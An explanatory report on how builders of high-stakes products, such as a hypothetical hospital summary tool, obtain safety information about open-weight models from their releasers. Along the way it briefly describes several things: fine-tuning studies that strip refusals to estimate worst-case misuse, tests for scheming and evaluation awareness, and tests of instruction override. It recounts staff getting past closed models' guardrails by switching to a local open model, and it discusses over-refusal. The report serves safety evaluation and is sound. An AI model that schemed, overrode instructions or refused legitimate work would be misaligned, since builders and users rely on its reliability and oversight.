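# How companies that build on open-weight AI models get safety information from the models' releasers

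## What is an open-weight model, and who builds products on one?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The download consists mainly of the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The developer sets these numbers by training the model, passing huge quantities of text or images through it and adjusting the weights little by little until the outputs improve. The weights contain what the model has learned, but nobody can simply read it off them, and someone can run the model without finding out which texts it was trained on.

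People often call such models "open-source". Longpre and colleagues explain in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of 851,000 models, that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires developers to release sufficiently detailed information about the training data as well as the weights. Few developers do so. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a review of the field, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the required information about training data.

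The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and runs the model on its own servers. Customers use it over the internet, through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send in text and receive text back. Some developers publish a model's weights and also run a hosted version. The two can behave differently because the hosted version often has guardrails, which are filters and checks that block harmful inputs or outputs. Guardrails are separate software, so downloading the weights does not by itself provide them.

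The releaser is the organisation that trains a model and publishes its weights. A builder is a company that puts the downloaded model into its own product.

### From the training run to the hospital

Suppose a small company wants to sell hospitals a tool that condenses long patient records into one page for the doctor on duty. It cannot afford to train a language model from scratch, so it looks for an existing one.

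That model comes from a releaser, which chooses the training data, trains the model, and then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. A careful releaser also does red-teaming, in which its staff or outsiders look for weaknesses by deliberately trying to make the model fail. At this stage the releaser knows nearly everything there is to know about the model, including what went into it, which tests the staff ran, and the results, even those that stay internal, but it knows nothing about the hospitals.

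The releaser then uploads the weights to a public repository. The main one is run by Hugging Face, a company whose site held more than three million public models at the start of December 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the company's autumn report. The weights usually come with a licence and a model card, a document that describes the model's uses, performance, limits and risks. Hugging Face can count downloads but cannot see what happens to a file afterwards.

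Builders very often get a model from a third party that has quantized it, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision so that it needs less memory. Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, has about 27 billion weights. They take up about 54 gigabytes at sixteen bits each, but only about 13.5 at four bits, which a single desktop graphics card can hold. Volunteers and small organisations make these conversions and upload the results as new models. Three such groups accounted for over 22% of recent downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data. Many conversions use GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen team had published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF copies of its Qwen models. Whoever made the other copies knows which method and settings they used, but had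 no part in the releaser's tests.

The company with the hospital tool may start from such a copy or from the original. Either way, it will probably fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data to suit a task. Here the data might be a few thousand record summaries written by doctors. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, noted in a 2024 report on open weights that customising a model this way typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training one from scratch. The fine-tuned model is a derived model, meaning any model made from another by fine-tuning, quantization, merging several models, or training on another model's outputs.

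The company then writes its own guardrails, connects the model to the hospital's record system and sells the product. It knows the task, the patients' data and its own changes, but it knows only what others chose to publish about the model's earlier development. The doctors who use the product are the ones who see its mistakes, and they may not know which model it runs on. So most safety information, meaning whatever helps a builder judge how a model may cause harm, starts with the model's releaser, who is furthest from the patient.

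### Why releaser and builder seldom meet

A company that buys access to a hosted model opens an account, accepts terms and sends every request through the provider's servers. The provider knows who the customer is, can watch for misuse and can change or withdraw the model. If something goes wrong, each side knows how to contact the other.

Releasers who publish a model's weights give up control over the model and can no longer see who uses it, according to NTIA. They also cannot take access back. Deleting the files from Hugging Face does not help much, since people who already have a copy can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

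The licence is the legal link between the releaser and the company building on the model, and it requires very little of either. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 carried permissive open-source licences, chiefly Apache 2.0 and MIT. Lawyers read such a licence as a one-sided grant. The releaser permits everyone to use, change and redistribute the model, and nobody has to sign, click or reply for the permission to take effect. The hospital company can therefore build and sell its tool without the releaser ever learning that the company exists. Some releasers add a list of forbidden uses, but Chae and colleagues point out that releasers often have no practical way to detect what people do with the model.

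Licences have become looser, at least among Chinese releasers. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) compared successive releases from the same companies in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese open-weight models. In 2024 Alibaba restricted two sizes of its Qwen 2.5 model to research, and DeepSeek limited large-scale commercial use of its V3. In 2025 both companies released more capable models under looser terms, Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 and DeepSeek R1 under MIT. By August 2026 more than four-fifths of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters (weights) had fairly permissive licences, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), a Chinese report on Hugging Face's data.

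Meta makes users accept conditions or provide some details before they can download its Llama models, but models with such requirements made up only about 3.6% of the 2025 downloads that Longpre and colleagues studied. A builder that rents an open-weight model from a cloud company instead of running it has a contract and someone to contact, but the cloud company did not train the model and may know no more about it than what is in the model card.

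Many builders see the lack of contact with the releaser as an advantage. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines sends no patient data to the releaser, and NTIA names healthcare and finance as industries where this matters. But the releaser also can't see how the model behaves there.

### Who releases, and who downloads

Until 2024, most people who built on open-weight models used American or European ones, mainly Meta's Llama and the early Mistral models. Chinese models have since overtaken them. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly, and in September 2025 Qwen passed Llama as the most-downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. The search company Baidu, whose chief executive had argued for closed models, went from no releases on the site in 2024 to over a hundred in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026).

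The size of the Chinese lead depends heavily on which models are counted. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading language models and leaves out the many small models that only sort or label text. Longpre and colleagues include models of every kind.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Chinese models | US models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | All kinds of model less than a year old; at most one download per user, model and day | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
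| Hugging Face | Downloads from its own site | The year before March 2026 | 41% | below China's share |
| Lambert and Brand | Leading language models; requests for model files | November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million |

The shares in the first row are low partly because Longpre and colleagues credited well over half of the downloads in that period to unaffiliated users and international online groups, some of which repackage models that Chinese or American companies trained. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, later reported more than three billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months, or about 500 million a month. That is far more than the 153.6 million that Lambert and Brand counted for Qwen in February. Growth may explain some of the difference, but a wider count probably explains a good part of it.

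None of these numbers measures use in products. A hospital group can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and run it on every patient, and Lambert and Brand warn that such a deployment may count as a single download. Automated software tests, meanwhile, download the same small models repeatedly. This helps explain why small models dominate the download counts. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), citing Hugging Face's summer report, says that models under one billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads among models of known size, and those above 100 billion for 1%.

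Derived models are a somewhat better sign of what people build on, because someone had to make each one. Lambert and Brand found that the Chinese share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. By December, over 170,000 derived models were built on Qwen, according to 凤凰网. Alibaba's own August figure, quoted by Rai, was above 300,000. A builder who prefers an American model also can't rely on the name on the model's page, because most of the American releases above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantized or converted versions of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻.

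Models have also grown. In data from Longpre and colleagues, the average downloaded model had 827 million parameters in 2023 and 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A minority of users with strong hardware raised the average, helped by quantization. Among the most popular models, quantized ones accounted for 1.1% of downloads in 2023 and 12.2% in 2025. In 2026, the largest Chinese release of each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters.

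Open-weight models trail closed ones in capability by a few months. Mozilla estimates the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and cites a four-month estimate from the research group Epoch AI. Hugging Face's autumn report puts it at two to five months on some benchmarks. These figures measure how long an open model takes to match a closed model's earlier score, and by then the best closed model usually scores higher.

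The lag also varies by task. Mozilla cites a test in which a model must find several facts scattered through a million tokens (word fragments) of text. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. Summarising a long patient record, as the hospital tool does, takes much the same skill, so a builder who relies on the average lag could badly misjudge how well the model will do this job.

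### What builders do with the weights

Many companies choose open-weight models for their lower cost. 凤凰网 reports a comparison in which the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 at designing web pages. GLM-5.2's list price was $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. Privacy was the other main reason in a developer survey that Mozilla published in July 2026. Of the developers who answered, 79% used open models, but only 51% had put one into production, compared with 63% for closed models.

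In the fuller results that Mozilla released in September, 27% of respondents named infrastructure costs as an obstacle, 26% named security, privacy or compliance, and only 17% named insufficient documentation. Most builders may find the documentation adequate, or they may not yet have needed the parts that are missing. The question combined documentation with learning materials and did not cover safety.

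Over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, also have verified accounts on Hugging Face, according to Hugging Face, though an account does not show that a company sells anything built on a downloaded model. No central source has complete information on where open models are used, as Meinhardt and colleagues observe, and high-stakes uses become known mostly when someone chooses to describe them.

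Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, describes a product built on an open-weight model in the introduction to the September report. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal. If the diagnosis is wrong, a family can lose part of its harvest.

Hugging Face also used an open-weight model in 2026, after an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems. Its staff first tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models, but those models' guardrails blocked the work, according to The AI Wire. The staff finished the analysis with a quantized copy of GLM-5.2 running on the company's own servers.

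## What does the builder of a high-stakes product need to know about the model?

The company with the hospital tool has narrowed its plan to two functions. When a patient is about to go home, the tool reads the record of the stay and drafts the discharge summary, which tells the patient's own doctor what happened and which medicines to continue. It also flags dangerous interactions among those medicines. The company runs its fine-tuned model on its own servers, and a hospital doctor checks and signs each draft.

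A bad draft can look just like a good one. If the tool leaves out the blood thinner that a patient started on the third day, the summary still reads well, so the family doctor has no reason to suspect a gap and may prescribe ibuprofen for a sore knee. Taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner can cause serious bleeding.

### Questions to settle before release

Before any hospital relies on the tool, the company needs answers to roughly these questions.

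| Question | Why it matters for the hospital tool | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model fail at this task, and for which patients? | A good average can hide a high error rate among, say, patients on fifteen medicines | The builder, by testing |
| What did fine-tuning and quantization change? | The releaser's results describe the original model | The builder, by testing before and after |
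| Which failures does the releaser already know of? | They show the company's testers where to look first | The releaser |
| What data went into training? | It may contain outdated drug advice, or the test questions themselves | The releaser |
| Which parent models does it have, and whose outputs trained it? | Faults can pass from one model to the next | The releaser, and whoever made the copy |
| How did the releaser test it? | A score may depend on guardrails that the download lacks | The releaser |
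| What changed between versions? | The company has to decide which tests to repeat | The releaser; testing gives a partial answer |
| Does the right information reach the model? | The model cannot flag a medicine that it never sees | Nobody, until the product is assembled |
| Do doctors catch the errors and act on the flags? | The doctor's check is the last one before the patient goes home | Nobody, until doctors use the product |

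If an answer is missing, the company's next step depends on the entry in the last column. It may be able to ask the releaser or pick a better-documented model, it may be able to run a test, or it may have to try the finished product in a hospital.

Training data is the clearest case of something that only the releaser knows. Suppose the company tests the model's knowledge of drug interactions with a public set of exam questions, and the model gets 92% right. If the questions and answers were in the training data, the score may measure memory more than knowledge. Only the releaser can search the data for them. The company could try to make the model recite a question word for word. Success would strongly suggest that the model had seen the question, but failure wouldn't show that it hadn't. The company can avoid the problem in its own test by writing new questions, but it still won't know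 how far to trust the scores in the model card.

By contrast, the company is better placed than the releaser to find out how often a draft omits a current medicine, because the releaser has neither the patient records nor the fine-tuned model. The company can run the tool on old records and have pharmacists compare each draft with the full list of medicines, but it needs many records to do this well. If the tool omits nothing in 300 records, its failure rate could still be about 1%, because a tool that fails on one record in a hundred has a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a mistake. If only 30 of those patients were on dialysis, the failure rate for dialysis patients could still be almost 10%. Measuring the failure rate for each patient group therefore takes many more records than measuring the overall rate, which adds to the cost of testing.

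Other faults appear only when the parts are combined. A hospital may list the medicines a patient receives on the ward separately from those the patient takes at home. If the company's software passes only the ward list to the model, the tool will miss every interaction with a home medicine, and no test of the model alone would reveal this. Doctors may also start to dismiss the tool's flags without reading them if it raises too many false alarms. The company can look for both problems by running the tool alongside the hospital's usual process before anyone depends on it.

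A releaser can also publish its test questions and scoring code along with the results. The company can then run the same test on its fine-tuned copy and see what changed, which it couldn't do with the score alone.

### What medical-device rules require

Medical device makers have used other people's software for decades, and the rules they follow already cover components whose history they don't know. Whether those rules apply to the hospital tool depends on the country and on what the tool does. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions, so the tool's flagging function would qualify in the EU. In the United States, it depends partly on whether doctors can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations.

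The main international standard for medical-device software is IEC 62304. The International Electrotechnical Commission published it in 2006, amended it in 2015 and confirmed it in 2023, according to LIMSWiki's *IEC 62304*. Its category "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP, covers generally available software not developed for medical devices, and older software without adequate records of its development. A general-purpose language model from Hugging Face fits the first description and, in most cases, probably the second, although the drafters had ordinary program libraries in mind.

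A device maker's duties depend on how much harm the software could do. OpenRegulatory's *SOUP List (Software of Unknown Provenance)*, a template for device makers, sets them out by safety class. The maker must identify every component of unknown provenance, even in software that cannot injure anyone. If injury is possible, the maker must also specify what the component has to do, how well it must do it, and what hardware and software it needs. In that case, the maker must also consider how the component could contribute to a hazardous situation and review its published lists of known faults, which the standard calls anomaly lists.

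For the hospital tool, the company would first record the exact model file, its version and, if a volunteer quantized it, the volunteer's identity. It would write a requirement, such as "every draft must list all current medicines", and work out how an omission could reach a patient. Then it would look up the known faults in that version.

This last step depends on the releaser, because the standard obliges the device maker to evaluate any fault list the supplier has published but doesn't oblige the supplier to publish one. A company whose model comes with no list can comply without learning anything about the model's faults. Language model failures are also hard to list as faults. An ordinary bug usually has a trigger that an engineer can reproduce and describe, whereas a model may omit a medicine from one summary in two hundred with no obvious pattern. The nearest equivalent to a fault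 list is the limitations section of a model card, but a sentence there such as "the model may produce inaccurate output" gives the company nothing to evaluate. A useful entry would name the task, the conditions and the failure rate.

MedDeviceGuide, a reference site for device makers, describes a duty to keep watching for new faults and security weaknesses in such components after the product goes on sale. When a component changes, the maker must assess the effect on the device and check again that the component meets the requirements. If the hospital company adopted a newer version of the model, it would have to repeat at least part of the testing.

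In November 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss devices that use generative models. One concern was that a maker building on another company's model may know little about the training data and have little control over later changes. Control is mostly not a problem with a downloaded model, because the file stays the same until the maker replaces it, but the maker may still know little about the training data. The committee advises the FDA and does not make rules, so its discussion did not give makers a right to information about that data.

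### What bank supervisors expect

Suppose a bank wants a similar tool to draft loan assessments. US bank supervisors have long published guidance on models that banks buy from vendors. In the 2011 version, they told banks to expect a vendor to explain the model's design and intended use, provide test results and state its limitations. They also expected banks to document and justify their own adjustments. Applied to a downloaded language model, this guidance would cover a good part of the table above.

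The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced that version on 17 April 2026 together with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still has a section on vendor and other third-party products, but it doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. The agencies left these out as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and no bank will face supervisory criticism for ignoring it.

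Federal guidance covers how a bank should validate a conventional credit-scoring model it buys, but it doesn't apply to a language model with 27 billion weights that the bank downloads to draft loan assessments, even though the language model is much harder to inspect. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that such tools still fall under the general risk-management expectations that apply to all banks. Those expectations leave the bank to decide what it needs to know about a model it didn't train. In April, the agencies said they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

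*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state bank regulators published more specific material for examiners in September 2026: questions, documents and risk tiers they may use when they look at a bank's AI. The group's members supervise about 79% of US banks. The OCC (2026) later released a federal framework on banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence". The term seems to cover fairly ordinary products, since the listed uses include customer service and fraud detection. The framework has separate parts on vendor risk, testing, documentation and extensions to model risk management.

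A bank can refuse to buy from a vendor until it gets the documents it wants. Neither a bank nor the hospital company has that leverage over the releaser of a model it downloaded free under an Apache licence. Both sets of sector rules require the company that uses a component to find out about it. Any duties on the releaser come from other law, such as the EU's AI Act.

### Figures that a builder can act on

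A published figure is most useful to a builder if it can change a decision. OpenAI (2026) published several such figures on 16 November 2026 in the model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images. The card covers training data, performance by demographic group, results on real traffic, tests by partner companies, intended uses and known limitations.

The classifier's weights are closed. Only organisations that OpenAI has approved can use its API to send images to the classifier. To qualify, an organisation needs a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software. The releaser of a downloadable model could still publish the same kinds of figures.

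A classifier like this estimates how likely it is that an image shows abuse. The user picks a threshold and sends the images that score above it to a trained reviewer. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of abusive images that the classifier flags, but it usually lowers precision, the share of flags that are correct. To choose a threshold, an organisation needs to know how much precision it would lose for a given gain in recall, and it needs enough reviewers to check the resulting flags.

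A builder can use some of OpenAI's figures to plan staffing. OpenAI estimated that, on images users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). At that rate, 10,000 flags a week would become 5,200.

The builder also needs to know which children the classifier misses most often. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test. It therefore missed images in the first group between two and a half and four times as often. An organisation that knows this can lower its threshold for all images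 and pay for more reviewers, or it can add other checks. If it had only an average, it would have no reason to do either. Rodriguez and colleagues add that the gap matters in practice only if the test images resemble real ones. According to ROOST, the card also reports weaker results for the youngest children and states that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video.

OpenAI made these measurements itself, and some of the praise for the card comes from people close to the project. Camille François, one of Rodriguez's co-authors, works at ROOST, which helped OpenAI connect the classifier to ROOST's review software. The card includes a call for shared, independent benchmarks.

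Builders can also misread figures of this kind by ranking results that measure different things. Newsroom America lists results from three early partners. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which is a measure of precision. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a share that depends on the company's policy on bans. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is a measure of recall for one type of image.

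Precision is especially easy to misread because it depends on how common the problem is. ROOST notes that OpenAI's card explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. The same applies to the hospital tool. Suppose it flags 90% of patients who have a dangerous drug interaction and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. In a test set with 500 patients of each sort, it raises 450 correct flags and 25 false ones, so 95% of its flags are right. On a ward where only 20 patients in 1,000 have such an interaction, it raises 18 correct flags and 49 false ones, so only 27% are right. A doctor who gets mostly false alarms may soon stop reading them. The company can't predict this drop in precision from the 95% alone, but if the model card also gives the recall (90%) and the false-alarm rate (5%), the company can make a first estimate from its own patient numbers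 and then check it against its own records.

Thresholds can also go out of date. OpenAI says in its developer documentation that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its general moderation service, so customers may need to recalibrate any rules based on the model's scores. The hospital company doesn't have this problem as long as it keeps the same model file and settings, although a change in its patients could still make its threshold unsuitable.

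Even an individual can publish such figures for a small downloadable model. The card for *Qwen3 CSAM Guard 0.6b v1*, a text classifier on Hugging Face, lists a suggested threshold for each variant, with the recall, precision and error counts at that threshold. The developer tested the classifier on 4,633 prompts that were kept out of training, covering 16 languages. The card also names the four larger models chosen to generate prompts and describes a known cause of false alarms, a pattern-matching rule that fails on some ways of writing a person's age. Much of the data seems to be machine-written, so anyone who adopts the classifier would need to check the threshold on real users' messages.

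## What safety information do releasers publish with the weights?

Releasers publish most of their safety information about a model in its model card. Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed the format in their 2019 paper *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted each trained model to come with a page or two on what it was for and how well it worked for different groups of people, so that others would be less likely to use it where it worked badly.

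### From a short form to a README file

Mitchell's model card has nine sections. The first gives basic details such as the developer, version and licence, and the second lists the intended uses and the uses that the developer rules out. The third, "Factors", lists things that might change the model's performance, such as a person's age or the type of camera. The developer then explains the metrics, describes the test data and the training data, and reports results separately for each factor. The last two sections cover ethical considerations and caveats.

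One of the two sample cards in the paper covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The hospital company would like a similar table showing how often a model omits medicines, with a row for patients on dialysis. But a language model, unlike a smile detector, can do many tasks, such as drafting discharge summaries, writing code and translating poems. Its releaser can't measure errors by group for every possible task, so most releasers report scores on general tests.

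Hugging Face made the card part of a model's web page. The card there is a text file called README.md, and its contents appear when a visitor opens the page. It can begin with a header in a fixed format that software can read. For a volunteer's quantized copy, the header might look like this:

```
license: apache-2.0
language: en
base_model: example-lab/model-27b
base_model_relation: quantized
```

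Hugging Face uses these lines to filter its catalogue and to link a copy to the model it came from. Whoever uploads the files writes the header, so a wrong or missing parent model can easily go unnoticed. Below the header, the uploader can write anything or nothing. Hugging Face offers an optional template with a section on bias, risks and limitations.

Developers later began publishing longer documents alongside model cards. In a technical report, a developer explains how it built and trained a model and how the model scored on benchmarks. A system card focuses on safety tests and covers the model together with its guardrails. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was about 60 pages long. For its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI returned to the name "model card". It explained that other people would build many different systems around these models, so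 it could describe only the part it supplied.

### Four releasers, item by item

The table compares what OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab, DeepSeek and Alibaba have published about some of their open-weight models. Thinking Machines is an American company led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. It released Inkling, its first open-weight model, in July 2026.

| | OpenAI: gpt-oss (2025) | Thinking Machines: Inkling (2026) | DeepSeek: R1 (2025) and V4 Pro (2026) | Alibaba: Qwen3 (2025) |
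|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks tested | Harmful requests, made-up facts, bias, biology, cyberattacks | Misuse, vulnerable users, weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | R1: harmful requests. V4 Pro: large-scale risks, including loss of control | No safety results in the model card |
| Version tested | The released models, and copies trained for harm | Inkling, and variants with refusals suppressed | With and without DeepSeek's guardrails | – |
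| Testers | OpenAI; outside experts reviewed the worst-case method | Thinking Machines and four outside organisations | R1: DeepSeek. V4 Pro: Concordia AI | – |
| Advice to builders | Add safeguards; do not use for diagnosis or treatment | Test for the specific use; add safeguards and human oversight | Add guardrails like DeepSeek's own | Recommended settings for running the model |

#### Risks and results

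OpenAI's gpt-oss model card covers ordinary failures as well as extreme risks. OpenAI tested whether the two models comply with harmful requests, whether users can override a builder's instructions, and how often the models make things up. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, the larger model gave false answers to 49% of questions and the smaller one to 53%, compared with 36% for o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models at the time.

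These rates can't predict how often the hospital tool will omit a medicine, because the tool works from a record it is given. They matter more for the flagging function. Unless the company connects the tool to a drug database, the model has to recall from its training which medicines interact, and a model that often invents facts about people may also invent facts about drugs.

OpenAI also ran a medical test, HealthBench, which grades a model's replies in 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by doctors. The larger gpt-oss model scored 57.6%, compared with 59.8% for o3, a much more expensive closed model. That is encouraging for companies building medical products, but a model that answers patients' questions well can still omit a detail from a long record. OpenAI warns in the model card that the models are not intended for diagnosing or treating disease.

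Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three sets of internal tests. The first covers weapons and cyberattacks, and measures both what the model knows and whether it can use that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covers direct requests for harmful content, as well as harmful behaviour when the model controls other software. For the third, staff paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that look similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio.

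The paired prompts can reveal both whether a model answers dangerous questions and whether it refuses legitimate ones. A model that answers "how much of this drug would kill someone?" may help a poisoner, but one that refuses every question about overdoses is useless on a hospital ward. A builder needs both error rates, because making a model refuse more usually lowers one and raises the other. Thinking Machines sums up the results of all three sets by saying its models were in line with other open-weight models, which helps the hospital company only if it knows how those models did.

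DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025 with a paper that dealt almost entirely with reasoning ability. Eight months later, it published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature* that added safety tests of R1 and of V3, the model R1 is built on. According to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025), the company found open-source systems particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks. DeepSeek rated R1 without guardrails about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and R1 with guardrails safer. A company that adopted R1 in its first week would probably have had a product on sale before seeing these results.

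Alibaba's model cards for Qwen3, from April 2025, contain benchmark scores and instructions for running the models, but no results from safety tests. The company later released Qwen3Guard, a family of models that sort prompts and replies into safe, controversial and unsafe. A builder can run one of these as a guardrail, but its accuracy as a filter is little evidence of how the main model behaves. Alibaba has since moved on to Qwen4. Both Alibaba and Tencent have announced that they will reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report. A company that builds security software on Qwen would want to know what Alibaba removed, since finding a weakness to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

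#### Testers and tested versions

Of the four releasers, Thinking Machines named the most outside testers for a single release, giving four organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of Thinking Machines' rules on model behaviour, and Handshake AI tested conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested). Handshake AI's work is the most relevant to a builder in healthcare, though such conversations will rarely come up in a tool that only doctors use.

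Builders can start using a model before all of its safety information is published. Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights and model card on 15 July 2026 and the longer account of its tests on 31 July. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to assess a version of V4 Pro labelled 0813, and Concordia published its report on 25 November. If the label is a date, as in DeepSeek's earlier version names, builders could have been using that version for more than three months by then.

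Builders also need to know which form of a model the releaser tested. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to run with most of its weights stored at about four bits each, and it tested and released the model in that format, so its scores apply to the file that people download. For most other models, the releaser tests a higher-precision version and someone else makes the four-bit copy.

#### Training data

None of the four releasers lets a builder search the training data, so the hospital company still can't find out whether a public set of drug questions was in it. Their published descriptions of the data are mostly short. OpenAI describes the gpt-oss data as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and says it filtered out hazardous material on biology and chemistry. The hospital company would have to test for itself whether that filter also removed some ordinary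 toxicology.

Thinking Machines trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. In his blog post *Inkling* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison called the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs, and he found "almost nothing of interest" in the separate document on training data. The Axios article *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final phase of training used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A builder who knows this can look up Kimi's known faults and test Inkling for them.

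Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen3 names several earlier Alibaba models as sources of synthetic training text. In September 2025, DeepSeek published a general explanation of its methods that covers its models as a group. It said the document was meant to help people use its models more effectively and to protect their "right to know". Chow's *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* reports that the company said its data came mainly from public web pages and authorised third parties and warned of made-up answers and abuse, all of which the hospital company could have guessed.

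#### Advice to builders

OpenAI tells builders that they may need extra safeguards to match the protection around its hosted models. It also advises them not to show users the model's written reasoning unfiltered, because it can contain false or harmful statements that the final answer leaves out. A doctor using the hospital tool, for example, might like to see why it flagged two medicines, but the reasoning could include an invented side effect.

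The *Nature* paper on R1 also describes how DeepSeek's guardrails work, and builders can copy the design. A keyword filter picks out conversations that may be risky, and a second model then reviews them using written instructions.

The chip company NVIDIA, which offers Inkling on its own site, tells developers to keep a human in charge wherever mistakes could be serious, to test the model for their use and to add filters and monitoring. This is sound advice, but it would apply to any model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists similarly general intended uses, ranging from coding assistants to chatbots, and the lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), for the smaller version, describes them in the same terms. A discharge-summary tool fits within these uses, but the hospital company can conclude from this only that Thinking Machines hasn't ruled the tool out.

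### Testing for the worst case

Once the weights are public, anyone can train a model's refusals away, so a releaser who tests only the finished model may underestimate what a determined attacker could do with it. On the day OpenAI released gpt-oss, it also published *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, in which Eric Wallace and colleagues asked how dangerous the model could become if a skilled attacker with plenty of resources fine-tuned it for harm.

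OpenAI's researchers modified gpt-oss in two ways. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to write and run code in "capture the flag" contests, where the player must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the modified models with other open-weight models and with leading closed ones.

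The modified gpt-oss scored below o3 on these tests. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below "High" capability, the level at which its internal rules require stronger safeguards, in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

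The study gives a better estimate of misuse than a test of the unmodified model would, although an attacker with better methods or later tools could still get further than OpenAI's staff did. It is much less useful to the hospital company, whose product could cause harm without any attacker, for example if a nurse relies on a summary that omits a blood thinner. The company fine-tunes the model on a few thousand harmless records, and OpenAI did not set out to measure how that kind of training affects a model's reliability.

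Thinking Machines also did a fine-tuning study to find the worst Inkling could do, and used a similar standard to decide whether to release the weights. It mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and concluded that this was unlikely. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make harmful abilities easier to use.

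Comparing a new model with existing ones is a reasonable way to decide whether to release it, because withholding it achieves little if people can already download one that is just as dangerous. But each strong release raises the baseline for the next comparison, so a series of small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any releaser having found a material increase. A finding that the model is no worse than comparable ones may be enough for the releaser, but a builder such as a hospital has to decide whether the model is good enough to use at all.

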